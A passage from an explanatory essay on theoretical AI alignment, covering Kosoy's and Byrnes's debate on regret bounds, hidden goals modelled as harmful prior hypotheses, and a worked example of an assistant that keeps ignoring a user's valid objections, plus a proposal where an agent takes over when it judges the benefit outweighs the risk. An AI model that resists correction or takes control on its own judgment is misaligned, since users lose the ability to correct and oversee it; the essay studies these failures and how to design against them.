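Kosoy replies with an analogy from cryptography, where a security proof covers every attack within its assumptions without listing the attacks. Such proofs still take a lot of work and depend on unproven assumptions. Kosoy also says that the aim is to define what a safe algorithm must achieve, not to commit to a simple Bayesian one. Kosoy has been developing a model of agents that learn how to think, in which a hidden goal inside the system appears as a harmful hypothesis in its prior.

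Both accept that a theorem protects the user only when its assumptions hold. They disagree about whether researchers can prove low regret for advanced systems without first solving the problems Byrnes lists, and no existing proof settles the question.

The finite-list model gives a small example of why assumptions about the user matter for correction. Suppose the assistant has settled on $\theta_1$ for the user outside the list, with odds of 30,000 to 1 against $\theta_2$. The user now objects and asks for format B. If the assistant treats the objection as one more answer to "A or B?", the odds fall by a factor of only $0.60/0.35$, or about 1.7, so the user would have to object 20 times in a row before the assistant switched. Ignoring the first few objections would be reasonable if the list were right, because they would probably be noise, but for this user it means resisting a valid correction.

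A designer can avoid this by having the assistant treat an objection as a sign that the list may be wrong. The assistant would then return to format B and test $\theta_1$ with direct comparisons before using A again. This rule does not follow from the regret bound, and the assistant would obey it even when its model implied that the user was mistaken.

Kosoy generally solves a simplified version of the problem first and then relaxes its assumptions. One such step replaced the $\beta$-rational advisor with a sane one, who still had to avoid every trap. A newer proposal, which Byrnes explains, allows for users who might enter traps. The agent considers a few plans that the user might have followed anyway and picks the one it expects the user to judge best later. If the user has at most a 1% chance of disaster in the next hour, an agent that chooses among five such plans has at most about a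 5% chance. The agent takes over only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs this added risk. The proposal still assumes that the user can estimate the chances of success and failure reasonably well.
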